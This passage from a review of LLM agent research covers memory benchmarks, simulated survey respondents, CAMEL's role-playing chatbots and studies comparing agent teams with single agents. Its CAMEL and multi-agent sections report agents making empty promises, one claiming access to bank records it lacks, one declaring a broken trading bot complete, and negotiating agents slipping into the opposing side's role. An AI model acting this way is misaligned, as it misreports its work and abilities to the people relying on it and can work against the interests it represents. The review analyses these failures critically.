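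A memory system is still cheaper than sending the full history when a user keeps coming back. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, building the memory for one user cost about 4.4 cents, and answering each question cost 0.13 cents. Sending the full history cost about 2.9 cents the first time and less for later questions, because providers discount repeated text by 90%. The memory system's total cost became lower after about ten questions.

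Most of these benchmarks also make retrieval look easier than it is in practice. *Leto* (2026) points out that their questions identify the information to look for. An agent booking a restaurant needs to recall a guest's allergy even if nobody mentions it in the request. *MemoryArena* (2026) gets closer to this by testing whether information from earlier sessions helps an agent complete later tasks. For now, agents are fairly dependable at looking up a stated fact, but much less so at keeping facts up to date or noticing which ones matter.

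### Interviews with 1,052 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated real people instead of invented characters like Smallville's. A voice-based AI interviewer, built on a variant of the Smallville architecture, talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, a sociological study, and added its own follow-up questions. The script begins with "Tell me the story of your life" and goes on to topics such as race and policing. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

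The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. They received $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus up to $10 per round from the games.

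To simulate a participant, the software put the entire interview transcript in the prompt and told GPT-4o to answer as that person. The software didn't need to search a memory stream, so the results are evidence about what an LLM can infer from an interview, not about Smallville's retrieval.

On the GSS, the agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. The participants themselves repeated only 81.25% of their answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second:

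normalised accuracy = agent's match rate / person's own repeat rate = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Dividing by a person's own consistency allows for the fact that an agent can't be expected to predict answers the person gives more or less at random. But it can give a less accurate agent a higher score. Suppose Ann repeats 90% of her answers and her agent matches 70%, while Ben repeats 70% and his agent matches 60%. Ann's agent scores 0.78 and Ben's scores 0.86, because Ben is less consistent.

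Random guessing would also get a normalised accuracy of 0.33 rather than 0, because the questions had 3.7 options on average and guesses would match 27% of answers. Subtracting chance from both match rates lowers 0.85 to 0.77. A score can exceed 1. For example, if someone picks "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" 20%, independently on each occasion, two of their answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always picks "agree" is right 80% of the time and scores 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68).

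The comparison between agents is more useful than the headline score. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and agents given a paragraph the person had written scored 0.70. The interview therefore added 14 or 15 points. Interview-based agents still scored 0.79 with 80% of the transcript removed. Interviews also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst predicted political groups from 12.4 percentage points to 7.9.

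On personality, the interview agents reached a normalised correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for agents given demographics and 0.75 for agents given the short paragraph. Their correlation in the economic games was 0.66, but their average error was no smaller than that of the simpler agents. The interviews therefore helped most in predicting how people describe themselves, and there is little sign that they improved predictions of choices in the games.

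In the psychology experiments, the human participants and the agents reproduced the same four of the five published results. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the sizes of the effects in people and in agents. This figure is largely determined by one experiment, on how much people blame someone for intentional harm, which had a very large effect in both groups. The correlation across the other four experiments is about 0.75. The agents also exaggerated effects, with one of 0.40 standard deviations in people coming out as 1.48 in the agents, and another of 0.33 as 2.97.

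In a late 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. Because the interview might already contain the survey answers, they screened 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey items that were too similar. They found that the agents still played the economic games too rationally, and wrote that their findings don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones. Three of the researchers, including Park, have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations.

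### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is an LLM given enough information about a real person to answer in their place. The dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. In a first test, twins built from it predicted people's answers to held-back questions 88% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers, which looks similar to the 85% for agents built from interviews.

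Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. They also measured how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

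| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The personal information hardly improved accuracy. It helped tell people apart, but the correlation of 0.2 was weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, the original model.

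The correlations from the interview study look much higher than those from Peng and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each person. Nearly everyone gives some of the same things higher ratings, so an agent that knows only the typical answers will correlate with almost anybody. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, and knowing the typical answers can't improve that correlation. Anyone who wants to predict which customers will buy a product needs this second measure.

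The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to give it. They showed the default effect (people's tendency to stick with a preselected option) in a classic published experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that the model had learned the published result and wasn't simulating the people.

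Predictions for whole groups are more accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the simulated and real distributions to match. On held-out questions from surveys of a familiar type, this was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% when every group was given the national figure. The simulation had the lowest error, but the national figures alone came within 1.1 percentage points of it.

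Simulated respondents seem to be much more accurate on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published this for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. Still, the result fits the contrast between the old and new default experiments.

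### The argument about validation

These comparisons are of single answers, but agents in a simulated society also interact, so their individual errors may cancel out or build up. Many of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review, first published as *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), relied only on whether the agents seemed believable. They argue that LLMs may make an old problem of social simulation worse, because researchers can't inspect the rules that produce an agent's behaviour. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that agents tend towards an "average persona", which is a serious flaw in a model of disagreement or of how unusual behaviour spreads.

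*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose team included CAMEL's lead author, simulated X and Reddit with up to a million agents. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this is possible because only some agents are active at a time and not every action calls the model. In the simulations, rumours spread, groups became polarised and agents followed the crowd. The team checked the spread of posts against real cascades on Twitter, and the herding against an earlier experiment with people, who followed others less than the agents did. These are better checks than believability ratings. But much simpler models can also produce cascades and polarisation, so a match with the overall pattern is weak evidence that the agents behave this way for the same reasons people do.

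Defenders of the method accept many of these faults but think they can be fixed. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the demanding goal of producing data that researchers can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". They recommend richer descriptions of people and training on social science data, and consider the method ready for pilot and exploratory studies. Anthis told Stanford HAI, in *Social science moves in silico*, that one more year of work could substantially improve the method.

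The best evidence for simulated people comes from predicting the results of experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans under each condition, and used the differences between conditions as the predicted effects. In an earlier working paper on the project, these predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. This is consistent with the weak results for digital twins, because predicting that one message will persuade more people than another doesn't require knowing which people it will persuade.

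### What simulated people are good for

In games, the goal is believability, and the Smallville ratings are direct evidence of it. It is also reasonable to use simulated people for rehearsal, such as practising a difficult conversation or trying out the rules of an online community, because a simulated person can help by raising an objection that a real one might. But characters as agreeable as those in Smallville may make the rehearsal too easy.

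Piloting a study is the use of simulated people with the strongest support. A researcher with 20 draft messages can use simulations to choose five to test on real people. But simulated effects shouldn't determine how many people to recruit. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who expected an effect of 1.48 standard deviations when the true effect was 0.40 would recruit about one fourteenth of the people needed.

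Simulations can also supplement a survey. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study methods that combine predictions with real answers. In the simplest version, a model might predict 60% support for a policy across a large population and 58% among the 500 people surveyed. If only 50% of those 500 support it, the researcher subtracts the eight-point error from 60% and estimates 52%. The real answers correct the bias, but the gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track differences between people. At best, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. With the digital twins' correlation of 0.2, the reduction is 4%, so 500 respondents would give about the same precision as 520 surveyed without the model.

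The evidence doesn't support replacing respondents altogether, especially on new questions, where surveys are most useful and the models least reliable. The Pew Research Center doesn't simulate public opinion with AI, its vice president Courtney Kennedy said in a Q&A reported in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). When Peng and colleagues used their twins to estimate an average answer, the typical error was about the same as from asking ten people.

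## CAMEL: two chatbots given roles and a shared task

The two chatbots in CAMEL play people to complete a task, whereas a simulated survey respondent only has to answer as a person would. One chatbot writes the instructions, which is hard for a person who doesn't know the field. Li and colleagues give the example of someone with no trading expertise who wants a chatbot to develop a trading application.

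### From an idea to a conversation

A person supplies an idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. One copy of gpt-3.5-turbo, the "AI user", plays the trader and plans the work. Another copy, the "AI assistant", plays the programmer and carries it out.

Before the two agents start, another call to the model, the task specifier, turns the person's idea into a concrete task. Its prompt includes a word limit and an instruction to be creative. In the example, the task became building a bot that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trades on the results, though the person had never mentioned social media. The specifier helps people who don't know what to ask for, but it can also give the agents a task the person didn't want.

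Each chatbot then receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that it gets before the conversation begins. From then on, the AI user U writes an instruction *I*, the AI assistant A writes a solution *S*, and the software adds the pair to the shared history *M*:

Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), …, (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

The AI user reads the conversation so far and writes the next instruction. The assistant reads the same history plus that instruction and answers it. The trader's first instruction, I₀, was to install the Python libraries needed for sentiment analysis and trading, and the assistant's reply, S₀, listed the libraries and the commands to install them. The trader then asked for functions that score a tweet as positive or negative, look up a share price and place an order. After 14 instructions, it declared the task complete.

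Li and colleagues call this method inception prompting. People write prompts only at the beginning, and after that the two models prompt each other.

An optional critic, either an LLM or a human, gives a person more control. Each chatbot proposes several versions of its next message, and the critic picks one. In one example, a "postdoc" and a "PhD student" are writing a research proposal, and the critic, a "professor", chooses the opening that starts with background reading over two alternatives. Li and colleagues compare this to tree search, in which a program considers several possible moves before committing to one. They give examples of the critic's choices but don't measure whether it improves the results.

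### What each line of the prompt was for

Much of CAMEL's design is in its two system prompts, which mirror each other. Most of the lines in these prompts address problems that occurred when two chatbots talked without them.

| Line in the prompt | Chatbot | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never forget you are a Python Programmer and I am a Stock Trader" | Both, with the roles swapped | Tells each chatbot its own role and its partner's |
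| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Assistant | Stops the assistant from taking over and giving the orders |
| Decline honestly if an instruction is impossible, immoral or illegal | Assistant | Prevents harmful, false or illegal answers |
| Start with "Solution:" and be specific | Assistant | Keeps the format consistent and prevents empty promises such as "I will do something" |
| End with "Next request" | Assistant | Keeps the conversation going |
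| Give instructions only in a fixed format, with or without an input | User | Produces pairs that are easy to use for training other models |
| When the task is done, reply only with an end-of-task marker | User | Prevents endless thanks and goodbyes |

Li and colleagues tested the prompts by removing the lines on format and conduct. The shortened version kept the roles, the task and the instruction never to flip roles. GPT-4 compared solutions from both versions and rated those from the full prompts better in 75% of comparisons.

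Removing only the required phrases "Solution:" and "Next request" had mixed effects. More conversations ended with the AI user declaring success, and fewer ended because the assistant had started giving instructions, but the assistant also made more empty promises. The format evidently made replies more concrete but didn't help the chatbots finish.

Neither test removed the roles, so the experiments don't show whether it helps to call one chatbot a trader and the other a programmer. Later evidence on expert roles is mixed. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models descriptions of experts suited to each task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a minimal description and 66.3% with a long one. Scores also fell for coding but rose for writing and extracting information.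 A role may therefore make an answer look more professional without making it more correct. This is a concern for CAMEL because its evaluation relied on judges' preferences.

### When the conversation stops

The software ends a conversation when any of these things happens:

- The AI user sends the end-of-task marker.
- The AI user gives no instruction for three rounds.
- The assistant gives an instruction.
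- Either chatbot reaches the model's token limit.
- The conversation reaches 40 messages.

The last rule limits the cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length. Without a cap, two chatbots that kept thanking each other could make thousands of model calls and cost hundreds of dollars.

Of these rules, only the end-of-task marker signals success, and it depends entirely on the AI user's judgement. The AI user has instructions in its prompt to send the marker only when the assistant's replies have solved the task, but nothing checks whether they have.

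In the trading bot example, the programmer wrote two functions called execute_trade. The first takes three inputs and decides whether to buy or sell, and the second takes seven and places the order. If both are in one program, Python keeps only the second. The main loop then calls it with three inputs, so the program would crash before making its first trade. The trader declared the task done immediately after receiving that loop. Running the code would have exposed the mistake, but neither chatbot could do that in this setup.

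### 25,000 conversations and four kinds of failure

Li and colleagues used CAMEL to produce training data. For the AI Society dataset, they had the model list 50 roles for the assistant and 50 for the user, from accountant to zoologist, and then 10 tasks for each pair, which gave 25,000 conversations. A second dataset, Code, covers 20 programming languages, 50 fields and 50 tasks, according to lead author Li's slides, *Building AI Society with Agents*. The team also had GPT-4 write and solve 50,000 maths problems and 60,000 science problems, and generated conversations about harmful tasks.

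The researchers found four recurring failures in the conversations:

- **Role flipping.** In a task about reviewing translations, the assistant began instructing the user to hand over documents.
- **Repeated instructions.** Asked to design an exercise for actors, the assistant said "Sure" and then copied out the request.
- **Empty promises.** Asked for a script, the assistant replied that it would write one, and stopped there. The paper calls these "flake replies".
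- **Endless loops.** Two chatbots kept saying goodbye to each other. One remarked that they seemed to be stuck in a loop, and then the goodbyes continued.

Role flipping was a common problem even with the final prompts. In AI Society, conversations most often ended because the assistant had given an instruction, although in some of these cases it may have been repeating one. In Code, they most often ended at the token limit, because programs use many tokens. A declaration that the task was done was not the most common ending in either dataset.

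*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests why roles slip. A chat model continues the character it has played so far in the dialogue. The prompt describes that character only briefly, and as the conversation grows, new text adds to the description or overrides it. If the trader has just written something that sounds like a programmer, the most natural continuation may also sound like one.

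Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, measured role flipping in AI Society by searching for the labels that the prompts require. They counted a flip when the AI user wrote "Solution:" or the assistant wrote "Instruction:". Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset, and flips were rare in the first six messages. The rarity of early flips is better evidence that roles wear off over time than the difference in length, which is weak evidence because a longer conversation has more opportunities for a flip even if the risk per message never changes.

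In one of their examples of a flip, an "accountant" asks an "actor" to retrieve three months of bank statements, and the actor promises to, although it has no access to any bank. After several such promises, the accountant apologises for an error and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction. The accountant then answers that instruction itself, promising to enter all the expenses into the accounting software. Das and colleagues found messages that broke the format in this way, often with apologies or praise, in 26% of conversations. When a conversation contained both a break and a flip, the break came first 89% of the time.

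CAMEL reports role flips in 2.94% of conversations, but this underestimates how often roles broke down. All the counted flips were by the AI user, probably because CAMEL ends a conversation as soon as the assistant gives an instruction. The count therefore leaves out the assistant's flips, which the stopping data suggest were much more common.

Das and colleagues also report up to tenfold differences in the flipping rate between occupations, such as web developer and accountant. The dataset has 500 conversations for each of the AI user's occupations, so at the average rate about 15 would contain a flip. Even if all 50 occupations were equally prone to flipping, chance alone would produce roughly a fourfold gap between the highest and lowest rates. Occupation probably does affect the rate, but by less than a factor of ten.

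Newer models still lose their roles. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, using models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike CAMEL's pair, the buyer and seller had different goals. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Depending on the model and the type of deal, an agent took on its partner's role in 5% to 70% of conversations, typically after seven or more turns. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 32.8%, and more reasoning did not lower the rate.

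The customer's agent slipped out of its role more often than the seller's, which fits with chat models being trained mainly to serve customers. Telling the agent to represent only the customer's interests helped but did not solve the problem. Requiring replies in a fixed structure reduced the failure rate to 9%, so requiring labels, as CAMEL did, was a reasonable idea. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for these failures only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal, so a measure of completed deals would have counted every conversation with a failure they found as a success.

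CAMEL-AI, the open-source organisation behind the software, still offers role-playing in its library. Its documentation says that role-playing lets agents "overcome" role flipping, empty promises and endless loops, but the evidence supports at most the claim that it reduces these problems.

### The comparison with a single answer

To test whether the conversations produced good solutions, Li and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from AI Society and 100 from Code. They compared CAMEL's solution to each task with a single reply from gpt-3.5-turbo. People cast 453 votes on the AI Society tasks without knowing which system had produced which answer, and GPT-4 judged the answers to both sets of tasks.

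| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL preferred | Single reply preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

These margins are too large to be due to chance. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty in GPT-4's 73% is about nine percentage points either way. Li and colleagues also describe the human and GPT-4 verdicts as highly aligned. Human raters and GPT-4 both clearly favoured CAMEL, but GPT-4 preferred the single reply more than twice as often as people did, and similar totals don't show that they agreed on individual tasks.

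The larger problem is that the judges never saw what the two chatbots had written. GPT-4 first turned each conversation into a finished answer, which the judges compared with an unedited reply from GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues had sensible reasons for this step, since GPT-4 could read longer texts and rewriting hid the format that would have identified CAMEL's answer. They call the result a summary, but their prompt told GPT-4 *not* to summarise. It told GPT-4 to extract the full solution, keep every necessary detail and present it as its own. A much stronger model therefore wrote the final version of CAMEL's answer but did not edit GPT-3.5's.

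GPT-4 edited CAMEL's answer but not the single reply, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CAMEL's lead came from two agents cooperating and how much from the editing. A control would have GPT-4 rewrite the single reply too. If CAMEL still won by a wide margin, the lead could be attributed to the conversation.

CAMEL also used far more computation than the single model it was compared with, because it made many model calls instead of one. A compute-matched comparison would give a single copy of gpt-3.5-turbo as many tokens as the pair used, perhaps by telling it to continue to the next step until it had a full solution. Li and colleagues came closest to this by asking gpt-3.5-turbo to think step by step before answering. GPT-4 still rated CAMEL's solutions better, by 68% to 28%. This makes it less likely that a better prompt alone would close the gap, but the single model still had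 only one reply.

The printed samples suggest that the single reply was also a weak baseline. In one task, an artist and a doctor were to create medical illustrations of the digestive system. The single reply did little more than restate the task, perhaps because the task was worded as a description of what the two would do together. CAMEL's answer contained no illustrations or plans for any, but it was more informative because it described the organs and common diseases.

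Another task was to build a tool that analyses film footage and suggests where to cut. The single reply gave six general steps and no code. CAMEL's answer included scripts to split a video into frames, reassemble them and track faces. None of the scripts suggested where to cut, and the answer ended with an instruction to develop them further for that purpose. A judge could reasonably prefer CAMEL's answer even though it doesn't complete the task.

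CAMEL's answers were generally longer, and the judging instructions favoured detail by asking people to consider comprehensiveness and GPT-4 to consider the level of detail. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may prefer longer answers even when they aren't better. LLM judges often have the same preference. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they chose the longer answer in about 65% of comparisons on average, though it may have been better in some of these. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a bias towards length in most of the models it tested, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.

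GPT-4 may also have favoured its own text. *Judging the Judges* found that self-preference varies between models, so its effect here is unknown. This bias can't explain the human votes, which favoured CAMEL even more.

The researchers could have evaluated the Code tasks more directly by running the programs. They left people out of this part of the evaluation because code is hard to assess without running it, but they relied on GPT-4, which didn't run it either. The 76% therefore measures how good the code looked to GPT-4. A judge that only reads the code could easily miss a mistake like the one in the trading bot.

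The votes show that people preferred the output of the whole system, including GPT-4's rewriting, to a single reply from GPT-3.5. That was useful to know in 2023. The paper also concludes that cooperation between the agents made the answers better, but that stronger claim needs the missing controls.

### A small model trained on the data

Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on their datasets of conversations and problems, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one try per problem, it scored 14.0%, compared with 10.5% for the original LLaMA-7B and 11.0% for Vicuna-7B, another model based on it. The gain over the original is equivalent to about six problems. With 100 tries per problem, the gain was larger, from 36.5% to 57.9%. gpt-3.5-turbo, which had written the conversations, scored 69.4% with one try.

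This result comes from running programs against tests, so it is firmer evidence than the votes. It shows that the data taught a small model something about programming, but not that role-playing made the data better. The training set also included GPT-4's maths and science solutions, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of ordinary question-and-answer data from the same models. Other developers still found the data useful, and Li lists MosaicML's MPT-30B-Chat and Nous-Hermes-13b among the models trained on it.

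## Whether several agents do better than one

CAMEL's evaluation couldn't separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computation. To get better evidence, some later researchers read the records of multi-agent systems to find where the work went wrong, and others compared one agent with several under the same limit on total computation.

### How teams of agents fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces, or full records of runs, from seven multi-agent systems. One system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, programmers and testers.

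The researchers first studied 150 traces closely and sorted the failures into 14 types. To see whether the types were clear enough to use, several people labelled the same traces independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.88. This measure corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels that match and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. If 50% would match by chance and the annotators matched on 94%, κ would be 0.88. An LLM then labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the human experts was somewhat lower (κ = 0.77), so the shares below are approximate.

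| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

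CAMEL's repeated goodbyes would belong in the first row and its broken trading bot in the last. Similarly, ChatDev's reviewing agents checked whether the code for a chess program compiled, but not whether the game followed the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes to ChatDev without changing the model. Clearer role instructions, including who may end a discussion, raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Checking the program against the overall goal raised it from the same 25.0% to 40.6%. The percentages match 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32, so the gains are three and five tasks. The fixes probably helped, but ChatDev still failed more than half the tasks.

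The taxonomy is useful for debugging, but it can't show whether teamwork caused the failures, because the study had no single-agent control. A lone ReAct agent also repeats itself, and the one that searched for a lamp it had already seen acted against its own observations. Other failures depend on how a particular system shares information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that work for different people and keep private records. Step repetition, lost conversation history and conversation resets had no counterpart there, because the taxonomy's versions of all three require a shared process.

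Some failures also happen because a weak model struggles with a complicated format. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case, a system called AgentVerse running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a set of maths problems, 57% of its failures occurred because the model didn't produce output in the required form, so the system never reached an answer. A single agent with a simpler prompt would have had fewer chances to fail this way.

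### The same allowance for one agent and for several

The missing control is the main subject of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same tools and prompts in five designs. One was a single agent. The others were teams:

- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the software joins their answers without comparing them.
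- **Centralised:** a lead agent divides the work, then checks and combines the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task over several rounds until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, and the others can also message each other.

A later version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. These are the average success rates, in percent:

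| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 (decentralised) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 (decentralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 (independent) |
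| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 (hybrid) |

The centralised team did 80.8% better than the single agent on finance, and the independent team did 70% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but this is little help in choosing a design because it mostly depends on which six benchmarks the researchers picked.

The traces suggest why the results differ so much. To answer a question about a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news, a second the company's filings and a third the likely effects on its operations. None of them needs the others' results until the lead agent combines them. But crafting a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, move the diorite to the grid and craft. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent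 could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

Under a fixed budget, splitting work this way leaves fewer turns for each agent. Suppose a team of three has 12 turns and uses three of them to coordinate, which leaves three for each agent. The team can finish a job made up of three separate searches of three turns each. But if the job is a single chain of seven steps, no agent has enough turns to complete it alone, and each one that takes over has to work from a summary of the earlier steps. A single agent with 12 turns could finish the chain with five to spare.

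But the budgets in the study were less equal than they sound. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps for every design, but the single agent stopped after seven turns on average, while the centralised and decentralised teams took 26 to 28 and the hybrid team 44. They also describe the tokens as matched, but the single agent had 2.8 times as many successes per token as the decentralised team and almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 47.7%), so the two can't have used the same number of tokens. The teams' losses are more convincing than their gains, because they did worse on PlanCraft despite taking more turns, whereas some of the 28-point gain on finance may have come from reading more.

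Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. A team plausibly has less to add when one agent already does well, but the evidence for this particular threshold is thin. The decentralised team gained on Workbench, where the single agent was far above the threshold, and no team gained much on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was below it. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench also used only 20 tasks per combination, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. When the researchers accounted for results from the same benchmark being related, the threshold term was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's own score remained significant, but that only means that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team.

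Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. It still makes sense that errors spread more in independent teams, because nobody compares the answers and a mistake goes straight into the result, while a lead agent has a chance to catch it. Centralised teams also left out facts established earlier less often, at 8.3% compared with 24.1% in independent teams.

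Talk between agents grows faster than the team does. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns *T* to the number of agents *n*:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For six agents the formula gives about 69 turns, and for ten about 157. They conclude that with more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, each has too little left for its own reasoning. But the best team size depends on the work and on what is measured. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams built applications, tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. Total tokens kept rising as agents were added, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't show that the applications were better.

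### Expert roles and extra tokens

CAMEL's conversations differed from its baseline in two ways: each chatbot had an expert role, and the pair produced much more text. The best way to test the effect of a role is to add a description of an expert to the prompt and change nothing else. In the experiment by Hu, Rostami and Thomason described earlier, adding expert descriptions lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A single model answered the same questions in both conditions, so neither teamwork nor a larger number of attempts can explain the difference. Telling a model that it is an expert doesn't give it an expert's knowledge, at least on factual questions.

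Extra computation can help even when agents have no roles. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) assigned no roles and let agents communicate only through a shared folder. They compared these agents with the best result from the same number of agents working separately. This baseline is much fairer than a single reply, and it separates the effect of communicating from the effect of making more attempts.

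On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, a team of *k* communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4*k* separate ones, although the best result was only about 8%. In another test, agents had to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. One agent's discovery can save the others from repeating its dead ends. Park, Kontonis and colleagues add that separate agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

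Roles can still be useful for dividing responsibility. ChatDev's gain from clearer role instructions came from settling which agent could end a discussion, which has little to do with pretending to have expertise. CAMEL's developers also divided responsibility in their later system, OWL (2025), which has a planner that breaks up the task, a coordinator that assigns the parts, and workers with different tools, such as a web browser or a document reader. OWL scored 69.7% on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching, reading files and calculating, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at the time.

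That comparison was between whole systems with different models and tools, so it isn't evidence that several agents beat one. The group also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to be a better planner, which raised its GAIA score from 36.4% to 52.7%. The architecture stayed the same, so the gain can be credited to the training. This suggests that how well the planner divides the work matters a lot, which fits the results on finance and PlanCraft.

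### Fermat's Last Theorem

The most impressive multi-agent work so far is in mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The agents took 11 days, produced about six billion tokens and wrote 13 million lines. The final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems.

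One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the agents. According to Anthropic, people's only mathematical input was occasional instructions, such as to get a theorem by Barry Mazur "done soon". The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

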